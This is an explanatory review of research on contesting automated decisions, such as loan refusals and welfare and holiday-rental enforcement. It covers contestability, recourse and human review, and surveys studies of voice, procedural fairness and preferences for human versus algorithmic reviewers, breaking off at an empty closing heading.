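# Contesting automated decisions: why people want to argue with them, and the case for human review

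## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely shapes, by processing data about them. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers use it to sift job applications, welfare agencies use it to work out who qualifies for benefits and to flag suspected fraud, and online platforms use it to remove posts and accounts. To contest such a decision is to challenge it after it is made, by arguing that it is wrong or unjustified. Contestability is the property of a decision process that makes an effective challenge possible. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists all write about contestability but do not fully agree on what it covers.

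In the literature, the decision subject is the person a decision is about. The decision-maker is the organisation that makes the decision and answers for it, whatever tools it uses. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's output is still the decision-maker.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender runs her details through a statistical model, which estimates a 0.58 probability that she will repay. The lender requires at least 0.60, so it refuses her. Her file wrongly lists a debt she has settled as open, and it omits a job contract she has just signed.

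A model's features are the pieces of information that go into it, such as income, existing debts and length of employment. The lender needs them because no one can observe in advance whether she will repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that decision-makers instead use things they can measure that correlate with what they care about. The score, here 0.58, is the model's estimate of the probability that she will repay. If the model's probabilities match what happens in practice, about 58 of every 100 applicants with her recorded features would repay.

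The threshold turns that score into a yes or a no, and the data alone do not determine what it should be. With a threshold of 0.60, the lender rejects 100 applicants who score 0.58 to avoid the 42 who would default, even though the other 58 would have repaid. This makes financial sense if the lender loses one and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because the expected gain and loss are then equal at 0.60. A lender with different costs would choose a different threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice as ultimately ethical, because it determines how many mistaken refusals the lender will accept.

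A decision is fully automated if no employee looks at the application before the refusal takes effect. If a loan officer sees the score of 0.58 and then decides, the score is only advice. The officer's decision is harder to challenge in one respect, because the applicant would have to understand how the officer used the score as well as how the model produced it. An officer can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. Huang and Grote (2026) point out this difficulty in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, but set it aside to concentrate on full automation.

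The lender may also use software, such as a chat assistant on its website, to tell her why it refused. This software did not make the decision and may have no power to change it. She could show it proof that the debt is settled and get an apology, but the refusal would stand until someone with authority acted on the proof.

### Explanation, justification, recourse and contestation

An explanation describes how the model reached the decision: the score was 0.58, the threshold is 0.60, and the debt listed as open lowered the score. This explanation can be accurate even though the debt is actually closed, because it describes what the model did with the file.

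Justification requires more, namely reasons showing that the decision meets some norm, such as accuracy, fairness or the lender's own policy. Huang and Grote reserve the word for the use of a model as a whole, which is justified if the model is reliable and fair enough to use on everyone who applies. That is for experts to test and document. In everyday speech people also ask for the justification of a single decision, which can be unjustified even when the use of the model is justified. Even a lender with a thoroughly tested model has no good reason to refuse an applicant over a debt she does not owe.

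Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. It usually starts from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had had one fewer open debt. To use this as recourse, she would pay off the debt and apply again. That doesn't help her, because she has already paid it off, but the explanation is a valuable clue that the record is wrong.

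Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person believes about the decision. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and tries to become someone who will repay, while one who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid all along. Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns a future decision and assumes cooperation, whereas contestation concerns a past one and is adversarial, since the lender may lose trust or face liability if the applicant is right. They also note that the person affected by the decision has to find the error, while the model's developers and the organisation using it are responsible for showing that it is reliable in general.

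The job contract is a borderline case. If she had signed it by the time the lender decided, the refusal was based on incomplete information and she can object to it. It would more naturally support a new application if she signed it a week after the decision.

The phrase "human involvement" causes a similar confusion because it can mean two things. A human in the loop takes part in each decision before it takes effect. Human review is a re-examination after an objection, by a person with authority to change the result. A loan officer who signs off every refusal is in the loop, but sees the same file the system used, with the same wrong debt in it. A reviewer also has the applicant's objection, and learns from it that the file is wrong. A lender could have either arrangement, both or neither.

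*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) records that American welfare agencies were already using both about two decades ago. Some systems automatically cut a medical provider's claim from twelve services to ten and left the provider to ask for administrative review. In Florida, by contrast, caseworkers interviewed applicants by telephone to judge whether they faced a "hardship" that justified extra months of cash assistance, and entered their conclusion before the system finished its work.

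### What can be contested

The recorded facts are the easiest thing to contest, since a letter from the creditor should establish whether the debt is settled. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant in much the same position, refused because her debts look too high relative to her income. The possible causes they list include a clerical error, out-of-date records and a wrong formula for the ratio. The last would be a fault in the system rather than in her file. Correcting a fact does not guarantee a different outcome, because the lender has to run the application again and the new score may still fall below 0.60.

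She might also accept every entry in the file but dispute what the model infers from it. The job contract could be grounds for this kind of dispute. If the model has no feature for a contract that has yet to pay a salary, there is no entry to correct. She would have to argue that a person with her record and a new job is a better risk than 0.58 indicates, which requires judgement about her case and perhaps evidence that the model cannot take as input.

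She could also dispute the rule itself, by arguing that 0.60 is too strict or that the lender should not count some feature against her. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a school that fails students for using generative AI in an exam. A student might deny having used it, or might argue that the school should not penalise its use. They leave the second kind of argument aside and ask only when decision-makers fail by their own standards. They reason that most disputes never reach a court, and that an organisation is more likely to give way in negotiation if the challenger appeals to principles it already professes.

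It can be hard for people affected by an automated decision to tell whether it rests on a wrong fact or a wrong rule. Colorado launched an automated benefits system in September 2004, and by April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, according to Citron. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Even after years of repairs, Citron found, people could not readily tell whether the system had misjudged their circumstances or applied a rule that did not exist. They may send in payslips to correct their income record when the record is accurate and the rule is wrong.

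Finally, people may object to the use of automation at all. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades after the pandemic prevented them from sitting exams. *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021), an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, reports that one of the main criticisms was the lack of any process for appealing the grades. It took public protests to get the algorithm's grades replaced with teachers' assessments, a remedy that went well beyond correcting individual results.

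Whoever sets up the procedure has to choose how far down this list a challenge may go. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) approaches this choice through Australian administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions about individuals. In one kind of review, the reviewer considers whether the official reached the right decision on the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace it. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the official acted lawfully, and sends the matter back if it finds a fault. The same questions arise for software, where a person might be allowed to challenge only the output, or also the inputs, the training data and the decision rules.

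### How the idea developed

Citron's article did much to shape the subject early on. American law had long required "due process" when government takes something important from a person, which at a minimum means notice of what the agency intends and an opportunity to be heard. She argued that automation weakened both. Notices no longer gave usable reasons, some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, and officials who held hearings tended to presume that the computer was right. An expert witness might overcome that presumption, but courts usually weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit, and deciphering a whole computer system for one claimant seems too expensive. The expense is easier to justify if what the expert found would also correct thousands of other decisions, but Citron thought the courts' test was poorly suited to counting that benefit.

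She was concerned with government agencies. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to scoring systems, calling for people to have meaningful opportunities to challenge adverse decisions when a score miscategorises them. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means.

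A right to object to an automated decision helps little if nobody has built the system to handle objections. Marco Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, therefore proposed "contestability by design", which requires a means of contesting decisions at every stage of a system's life, from planning onwards. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, also wanted the right to contest to guide how engineers build systems, and insisted that it means more than getting a human to intervene or registering general opposition to the outcome.

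Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned these proposals into a framework in 2022. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) summarises it as five features of a system and six practices for the people who build and run it. The features are requests for human review, explanations, built-in safeguards, controls for influencing automated decisions, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices include assessing possible harms early and having third parties oversee the system. On this view, the loan applicant's objection is a late and fairly small part of a process that should have started before the lender chose its model.

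### Disagreement about the term

In April 2019, the Australian government opened a consultation on eight voluntary principles for AI. One was contestability, which the government described as an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm that affects a person. The consultation offered an unusual chance to learn what people outside this literature think contestability means. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read all 116 publicly available submissions and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or similar terms. The contributors included Microsoft, the National Australia Bank, universities, community organisations and private individuals.

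They did not agree on what contestability is. Some regarded it as a principle in its own right, and a couple of these tied it to democracy. Others saw it as one part of accountability or fairness, or simply as a tool for putting such values into practice. Lyons and colleagues warn that if contestability merely serves transparency, a decision-maker might supply an explanation, consider the duty met and treat the chance to object as optional. The loan applicant would then receive an accurate explanation of how errors in her file led to her refusal, but have nowhere to send proof of them.

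The submissions agreed more on other points. They saw contestability as protection for individuals against a more powerful organisation. Most imagined it working much as it does for human decisions, through internal complaints, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts. Some asked for a human reviewer. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wanted human review to be available even when a person had made the final decision with a machine's help. Few asked whether procedures designed to catch human error would suit opaque software. The National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision can introduce bias and inconsistency.

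These findings show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view is. Most of the submissions came from universities and business, and Lyons and colleagues caution that the communities most exposed to automated decisions were poorly represented in them.

Later work has not settled what contesting a decision means. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in the design and regulation of AI for *Two Means to an End Goal*. They had the experts sort 40 cards naming ways to explain or contest a decision, and discussed with them a French system for detecting welfare fraud. The term still had different meanings in technical, legal and organisational settings. The interviews also revealed a difference between going to court and using other channels, and between objecting alone and as a group.

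Definitions in recent papers vary just as widely. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) defines contestability as any mechanism that lets stakeholders dispute, review and revise an automated outcome. Huang and Grote's definition is much narrower and requires that the subject of a decision receive information that gives her grounds to demand its reversal or review. They want to separate one person's complaint from the question of whether anyone should use the model, because the two require different information. This separation is sensible and makes the concept easier to test. But their definition covers only the evidence the applicant has and, as they acknowledge, leaves the procedure for hearing her to the surrounding institutions. Lyons and colleagues include that procedure in contestability. An applicant who has been refused needs both evidence that the file is wrong and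 a person or office with the duty to examine it and the power to reverse the refusal.

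## Why do people want to argue with the decision and convince whoever explains it?

The applicant whose lender overlooked a settled debt may want only the loan. If so, any approval would satisfy her, even one caused by a second mistake. But people who dispute decisions often want other things too, and they can get some of these without the rest.

She may want the lender to correct its record, even if her new score is still below the threshold. She may want someone to understand her situation, including the new job contract that the model cannot take into account. She may want the lender to respect her enough to hear her account of her own finances. An employee could do that and still refuse the loan, or could approve it while being rude to her. She may also want someone to take responsibility, perhaps by apologizing or by paying her for the time she spent proving the lender wrong.

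These motives require different remedies. Software that fetched the creditor's latest records would correct the error, but nobody would have listened to her. A patient employee could listen to her for an hour but would need access to the file to correct the error.

The motives also help explain why people argue with a call-centre clerk or a chat assistant that can explain a decision but cannot change it. An applicant who cared only about winning would ask who can change the decision and save her arguments for that person. Some callers no doubt think the clerk can change it, or hope he will pass their arguments on. Research on how people judge procedures suggests that many would still want to be heard even if they knew he would do neither.

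### Having a say when it cannot change the result

Psychologists use "voice" to mean the chance to state one's view in a decision process, whether or not it changes the result. Much of the research on voice grew out of work on court disputes. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control a party to a dispute can have. Decision control is power over the outcome, such as the power to reject a proposed settlement. Process control is power over the evidence and arguments that the decider hears. People who go to court give decision control to the judge but may keep a good deal of process control.

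Thibaut and Walker found that people tend to think a procedure is fairer when the parties present their own cases than when the court runs the inquiry, even if they lose. They argued that people value this process control because it gives them indirect influence over the outcome and makes the judge more likely to reach a fair one. On this account, the loan applicant wants to speak because speaking may get her the loan, or at least a correct decision.

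Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether people value having a say only because it lets them influence the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, an experimenter set goals for 179 undergraduates working on a task. Some students could give their opinion of the goal before the experimenter set it, some could give it only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control accounted for only some of the benefit of having a say.

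This is good evidence that people value being heard for more than its effect on the outcome. It's weaker evidence about how people react to being refused a loan, because the students had little to lose and a person had invited their opinions. Someone who has to fight for a hearing over a decision that affects her rent might be less content with a chance to speak that comes too late to change it.

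Tyler and Lind offered an explanation for the remaining benefit in *A Relational Model of Authority in Groups* (1992). They argued that people infer their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. People look for signs that an authority is neutral, means well, and respects them as full members. An official who listens gives such a sign even when the answer is no. If this is right, a clerk who can't change the refusal can still give the applicant something she wants by acknowledging that her objection makes sense. A chat assistant could produce the same words, but she would presumably value them as much only if she took its attention as a sign of the lender's attention.

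### A letter about a holiday rental

The theory predates such automated decisions and does not show what people would say when they received one. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, put this question to 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands or Spain. Each participant read a fictional letter in which their own city's housing department said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental. The department issued a first warning, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, and allowed six weeks to object by telephone. It also said that it used an AI system in its investigations.

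The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed as of January 2024. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported an address, the software would estimate the probability of illegal letting, and civil servants would use the estimate to decide whether to investigate further.

All the participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them. They could imagine that they had broken the rules, had let the home with a licence, or had not let it at all, and they could not choose a response until they knew what the accusation was based on. Some admitted that they might not have known the rules and would accept the warning if the city gave good reasons. That counts against the cynical view that people contest decisions only to get their way, although the fine was imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by being reasonable.

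The researchers then showed them an information sheet about the system. It listed the features that had raised the estimated risk, with a weight for each, such as 3.87 for the street code, 2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, and 0.63 for the floor area. The sheet explained the estimate, but one participant wanted a justification and asked the city to drop the figures and "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

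Participants' knowledge of AI affected what else they asked for. Yurrita and colleagues recruited seven people each with low, medium and high AI literacy. Those with low literacy mostly did not care how the system worked, because they did not see how they could use the information. They would have disputed whether the decision was correct, the city had proof, the policy behind it was appropriate and the law allowed the use of AI. People with more knowledge also asked for information about the data, which could support a complaint about bias, discrimination or privacy, though many were unsure how to use it. Only those with experience in AI fairness wanted to question the model, including its weights and its developers' choices.

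Even so, participants generally wanted to clear up their own case, and nobody's first concern was the algorithm. Some began to question the system only when they imagined that they had never let the home. Someone with a licence can simply send it in, but proving that no tourist ever stayed is hard, and people with no other defence are more tempted to argue that the software is unreliable. Some also objected to the system only after reading the information sheet, which a few said they would not have opened outside the interview. A city that judged demand by the questions people send in would probably underestimate how many would object to the system if they knew more about it.

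Participants wanted to talk to someone before they decided whether to object. They expected the officials handling the case to explain jargon and help them work out what the information meant for them, with as little effort on their part as possible. This gives people a practical reason to argue with whoever explains a decision. A homeowner who says "But I had a licence" is objecting, but also finding out whether the city knew about the licence. From the official's answer, the homeowner can learn whether there is a mistake to correct and what proof would settle it, even if a different official has to correct it.

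Participants generally preferred a human reviewer for the objection itself. They thought an AI reviewer could not change the result, while a person could answer more than the frequently asked questions and handle cases the rules do not clearly cover. Many also wanted the reviewer to be an expert in AI. They hoped for someone who would listen and look for a solution with them. One participant contrasted this with a "nameless bureaucrat" who takes no real interest in the problem. The hope for a reviewer who listens fits the relational account well. The belief that AI cannot change the result is a different kind of reason, because it concerns authority. A city could give reviewing software the power to cancel a warning, or deny that power to the person who answers the telephone.

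A few participants saw the process as a fight, and many wanted an independent third party to help offset the reviewer's greater knowledge. They also resented having to contest a false accusation. They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One thought that city employees should contest the system's output before sending any letter. Another said that City Hall should answer to citizens for the software even if a contractor built it.

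Interviews like these can reveal people's reasons but are a poor way to estimate how common each reason is. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, and none had received such a letter. People with less education, or those facing a real penalty, might care more about winning and less about the quality of the conversation. The researchers disclose that they had argued for contestable systems before the study.

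### Do people expect to influence a human reviewer?

In larger studies, researchers have asked people directly what kind of review they want. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) used a choice-based conjoint analysis, in which participants repeatedly chose between review processes that differed in who conducted the review, whether the person affected could take part, and how long it took. The researchers used the pattern of choices to work out how much weight people gave to each feature. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. When asked which process was fairest and why, participants mentioned the likelihood of a favourable outcome, but also dignity, human involvement and the chance for someone to understand them and their situation fully. These answers include most of the motives that the loan applicant might have. Since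 those motives all favour much the same procedure, we can infer little about people's motives from their preference for it.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggested that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable outcome, and prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. This is close to Thibaut and Walker's original account, with the reviewer in place of the judge. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them exert influence and make sure that the reviewer understood.

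The link with desire for control fits this explanation, but it also fits others. People who like to be in control may also distrust software more, or worry more about being misunderstood. Influence and understanding are also hard to tell apart in practice. If the applicant gets the reviewer to understand that she paid the debt, she has influenced the reviewer in the way a review is supposed to allow.

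*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, points to one reason software might seem harder to influence. Organisations adopt algorithmic decision-making partly to make their processes more regular, while the people affected see it as reducing flexibility and compassion. Both groups may be describing the same property. A lender sees treating every score of 0.58 alike as consistent, but an applicant with a good reason to be an exception may find it rigid.

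### When people choose the algorithm

Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that people simply want to deal with a human. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they delegated a decision completely. Earlier research had reported algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform better. Critics point out that some of those experiments told participants more about the human's expertise than about the algorithm's.

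In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) tried to compare human experts and algorithms fairly by giving participants the same kinds of information about both. Participants chose between an expert and an algorithm, each of which offered high or low benefits and either did or did not leave them the final say. In two experiments the task was to invest in the stock market, once in an imagined scenario and once with a real £1. In a third it was to find a match on a dating service, where the benefit was a more accurate match. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), so an average of 4 means no overall preference.

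| Experiment | Participants | Average preference | Variation explained by benefits (algorithm's; human's) | Variation explained by control (algorithm's; human's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 3.75 | 25.5%; 20.1% | 1.4%; 2.0% |
| Real £1 investment | 210 | 4.09 | 24.8%; 21.4% | 0.5%; 0.0% |
| Dating | 210 | 3.50 | 10.1%; 7.5% | 14.8%; 13.3% |

The average preference for the human was statistically significant only in the dating experiment, and it was small. Participants' choices depended far more on what the human or the algorithm offered. Investors favored the higher return, while people looking for a date cared most about keeping the final say. Schaap and Bosse conclude that there is little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms, and the data support that conclusion for choices like these.

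The control in these experiments was the right to reject the investment or the date. In Thibaut and Walker's terms this is decision control, which the refused applicant does not have and will not get by appealing. She can hope only for process control, which none of the three experiments varied. An earlier series of three experiments by the same group, with 1,192 participants in Britain, gives weak evidence about people in her position. In one of the two investment experiments, participants who had no say over the decision were more willing to use a human expert than an algorithm, by 5.07 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. The gap nearly disappeared when they had the final say. This would make sense if people thought they could still reason with a human who held all the power, but the other two experiments did not show the same pattern, so it may be a chance result.

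*Worse Than Human?*, by Bambauer and Risch, examines decisions closer to those people contest. It collected 3,971 usable responses from American online workers, each of whom read about one of four situations: applying for a bank loan, seeking a place in a clinical trial, disputing a traffic fine, or hoping to win a coffee-shop gift card. The survey assigned either a human or an algorithm to decide, described how the two compared, and let the respondent switch. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. For the bank loan, 58.4% did, according to *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings.

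The overall majority for the algorithm is partly due to the survey's design, which described the algorithm as equal to the human or better on price and speed, but never as worse. When the algorithm offered a better price, 61% chose it, against 43% when the price was the same. When neither price nor speed differed, only 38% chose it. With everything else equal, 65% wanted the human when the accuracy of both was unknown, and 60% still did when they learned that both rarely made mistakes. People therefore preferred human decision-makers, but many would give that up for a better deal. The preference was also weak enough for the starting point to matter. Of those first assigned to an algorithm, 62% stayed with it, and 58% of those first assigned to a human stayed with the human.

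Of the four situations, only the traffic fine involves contesting a decision. A motorist ticketed for not stopping completely at a stop sign thinks the ticket is unfair and has decided to fight it. In this situation, 56% of respondents wanted a human judge, even though the judge, like the software, would hold no hearing and look only at the submitted information. Bambauer and Risch attribute the result to higher stakes. That can't be the whole explanation, since a bank loan usually matters more than a fine of a few hundred dollars, and people were as willing to let an algorithm decide on the loan as on the gift card. Perhaps people want a human more once they have a grievance. The clinical trial complicates this, because respondents were also less inclined to choose the algorithm there than for the gift card, though nothing was in dispute.

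The survey also accidentally gave some respondents a real grievance. Its software checked whether they were paying attention, and 296 people failed and lost their fifty-cent payment. More than twenty of them wrote to the researchers and asked a human to override the software, although they earned money from online tasks and might have been more comfortable than most with automated decisions. But the great majority of those rejected did not write, and those who did had no automated appeal to try instead. The episode shows that some people will appeal to a human over a very small sum, but not that they would have rejected an automated appeal that could have paid them.

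Most of this evidence concerns whom people would choose before they know the outcome. An applicant might reasonably want a fast, cheap algorithm to assess her loan and a person to hear her objection if it goes wrong. Once the algorithm has refused her, she has a particular reason to doubt it that she lacked when she applied. The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed took roughly this view, as they were generally not opposed to algorithms for the initial decision but insisted on a human reviewer. The findings on delegation therefore undermine the claim that people dislike algorithms as such, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that people want a human when they object.

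### Is the wish for influence a reason to grant it?

A review is useful only if the reviewer is open to influence of some kind. A reviewer who would uphold a loan refusal whatever the applicant sent in would help neither the applicant nor a lender that wanted to learn about its mistakes. So even if Lyons and colleagues are right that people favour human reviewers because they hope to influence them, that is not enough reason for an organisation to withhold human review, though it may reasonably want reviewers who are not easily swayed.

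A letter from the creditor is evidence that the debt is settled, and it ought to change the reviewer's mind. The applicant might also be glad to win through tears, persistence or a shared home town, but these are not evidence that she will repay. Some people are also much better at persuading a reviewer than others. In the holiday rental interviews, the imbalance between homeowner and reviewer was worse for people who knew little about AI, or who had moved from another country and did not know how the local public administration worked. A reviewer who yields to confident, well-connected people would favour those who already have an advantage, which is one way human review could introduce the bias that the National Australia Bank warned about.

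One way to tell the two kinds of influence apart is to ask whether the person would accept the same kind from the other side. A homeowner who wants the city to consider her licence can hardly object if it also considers a neighbour's dated photographs of tourists with suitcases. She would object if the official dropped the case against someone else, or pursued the one against her, as a favour to a friend. The loan applicant has no opponent, but other applicants also scored 0.58 and never telephoned. If the lender makes an exception for her because she was charming, it treats them worse for no good reason. They would have no complaint if it did so because she proved that her file was wrong, provided that it would do the same for them.

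Bambauer and Risch argue that policy should take people's preferences seriously because people are usually the best judges of their own interests, and because reforms that go against popular attitudes are harder to carry out. They accept that the first reason weakens when one person's choice harms others. In their survey, the choice affected only the person making it, whereas a successful appeal can cost the lender money or let an illegal rental continue. The preference for a reviewer who can be persuaded is therefore a weaker guide to policy than a preference about who should decide one's own loan application.

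A chance to object can also make people feel they have influence when they have none. The students in the 1990 experiment thought the procedure fairer when they could speak, even though the experimenter had already set the goal. A lender could exploit this by hiring friendly people to hear objections and giving them no authority to change anything. Applicants might leave more satisfied, but those who came to correct an error would have wasted their time, and some would have given up other ways of getting it corrected. A lender that can offer only a sympathetic conversation should tell applicants so at the start.

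The wish for influence is therefore a reason to provide a reviewer who must consider relevant evidence and can act on it. By itself, it is not a reason for that reviewer to be human. To influence the result, the applicant would choose a software reviewer if she knew that it would reopen her file on receiving the creditor's letter and that the person on the telephone could only apologise.

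## Does a chance to object, or a human reviewer, make the decision seem fairer?

People who say they would choose a human reviewer may not think a decision is fairer when they are offered one. To test this, researchers describe a decision to several groups of people, include an appeal or a human in only some of the descriptions, and compare how fair each group thinks the decision was. This measures perceived fairness, which can differ from fairness by an outside standard. For example, applicants might think a lender's decisions are fair even though its model is biased.

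Psychologists who study organisations divide perceived fairness into four kinds:

- Distributive fairness concerns the outcome, such as whether the loan applicant deserved a refusal when others got loans.
- Procedural fairness concerns how the lender reached the decision.
- Interpersonal fairness concerns whether its staff treated her with politeness and respect.
- Informational fairness concerns whether it gave her an adequate account of what it did.

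An applicant might be refused because of a debt she had already paid, and a rude clerk might explain the refusal fully and honestly. She could then rate the information highly and everything else badly.

Researchers usually measure perceived fairness by asking people how much they agree with a few statements and averaging the answers. One widely used scale for procedural fairness, by the psychologist Jason Colquitt, has seven items, which cover whether people could express their views, whether they could influence the outcome, and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, based on accurate information, open to correction and ethical. Because the answers are averaged, a process can score high overall even when people rate their chance to express their views very low.

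### Offering an appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 online participants about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for either a house or a holiday. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story. Some versions explained how each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the result. In some, a bank employee checked cases where the software had low confidence, while in others the process was fully automated. Depending on the version, Kim could not contest the decision, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a new person to decide afresh using the original information.

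Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and the chance to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. The chance to appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in procedural ratings that the other factors did not explain. The type of appeal made no significant difference. Neither the employee's checks nor the purpose of the loan, a house or a holiday, had a detectable effect on procedural fairness.

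Most of the benefit of an appeal came from the item about whether decisions can be corrected, which is unsurprising because an appeal is a way to correct decisions. Scores for voice also rose, but stayed negative on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send new information, and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Scores for influence over the outcome were −1.69, −1.21 and −1.30 in the same three cases. Participants thought an appeal was better than no appeal, but did not think it gave Kim a real say.

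The comparison may also overstate the benefit of offering an appeal. The researchers told participants in the group without one that time constraints ruled it out. Some of the difference may therefore reflect annoyance at the bank's refusal to hear Kim, and participants might have rated the bank higher if it had never mentioned appeals.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing the removal of social media content with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, but also to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal about one post can't settle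 those larger complaints, which may partly explain why the appeals didn't improve perceived fairness.

Having a say before the decision seems to work better. In *Let the user have a say* (Hellwig, Buchholz and colleagues, 2022), 138 people monitored temperature scales while a computer system decided how many they would have to watch in the last round. Those who could tell the system how many they wanted rated it as fairer than those with no say did, and higher fairness ratings were associated with more trust in the system and more job satisfaction.

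*Control! Why employees should have a voice in automated decision-making* (Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier, 2025) reports two later studies, each with 108 people, in which participants imagined a decision at work. Having a say increased their satisfaction and trust whether a human or a computer made the decision, and a stronger sense of control helped explain the effect. This fits Thibaut and Walker's view that people value voice for the influence it gives them.

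### Adding a human to the decision

Other experiments have found that involving a human clearly makes a decision seem fairer, although the loan experiment suggests it makes no difference. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 223 online participants a description of a city's procedure for detecting illegal holiday rentals, the subject of their earlier interviews with people who let their homes. In the fully automated version, AI assessed the reported address and its output determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the hybrid version, AI screened the address, and a civil servant evaluated its output and made the decision. The researchers also varied whether the AI applied rules or estimated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

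Before rating fairness, participants judged three qualities of the decision-maker: ability, benevolence (whether it means well towards the people affected) and integrity (whether it sticks to acceptable principles). They rated the hybrid higher than full automation on all three, although the researchers had not planned the integrity comparison in advance. Benevolence ratings were still negative for both, at −0.49 for the hybrid and −1.68 for full automation on a scale from −3 to 3. Neither the kind of model nor the source of the data significantly affected integrity ratings by itself.

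The hybrid also scored 1.25 points higher on fairness. The researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor affects another through a third. Perceived ability could account for the whole 1.25 points, and so could perceived integrity when tested separately. Perceived benevolence did not predict fairness once they controlled for the other two. This suggests that people think a procedure with a civil servant is fairer more because they expect competent and principled decisions than because they expect kindness.

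That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers controlled whether people read about a civil servant, but not whether they believed the civil servant was capable. Perceived ability and perceived integrity each seem to explain the entire effect, so they must overlap a great deal. Participants may simply have formed a good or bad general impression and given similar answers to all the questions.

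Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) tested hybrid decisions on a much larger sample in *Humans versus machines*. They collected fairness ratings from 3,930 people in a panel drawn at random from the German population. Each person read four short descriptions, one each about banking, employment, early release from prison and services for the unemployed. A program made the decision, recommended one to an employee, or only supplied information. People rated a recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than a decision by the program alone. How much they wanted human oversight depended on the context.

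Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, looked more closely at how much the human does. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States, who read about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Each participant read about only one of four procedures and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
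|---|---|---|
| Official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm assesses; official always makes a separate analysis and decides | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm assesses; official only sometimes makes a separate analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides; official cannot override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought the most thorough hybrid was the fairest, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why they liked full automation least. The differences are modest, and all four procedures scored above the midpoint. For police searches, an officer deciding alone scored about the same as the algorithm (4.51 versus 4.50). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that distrust of the police may be the reason. If so, adding a human makes a decision seem fairer only when people trust that kind of human.

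### Why the results conflict

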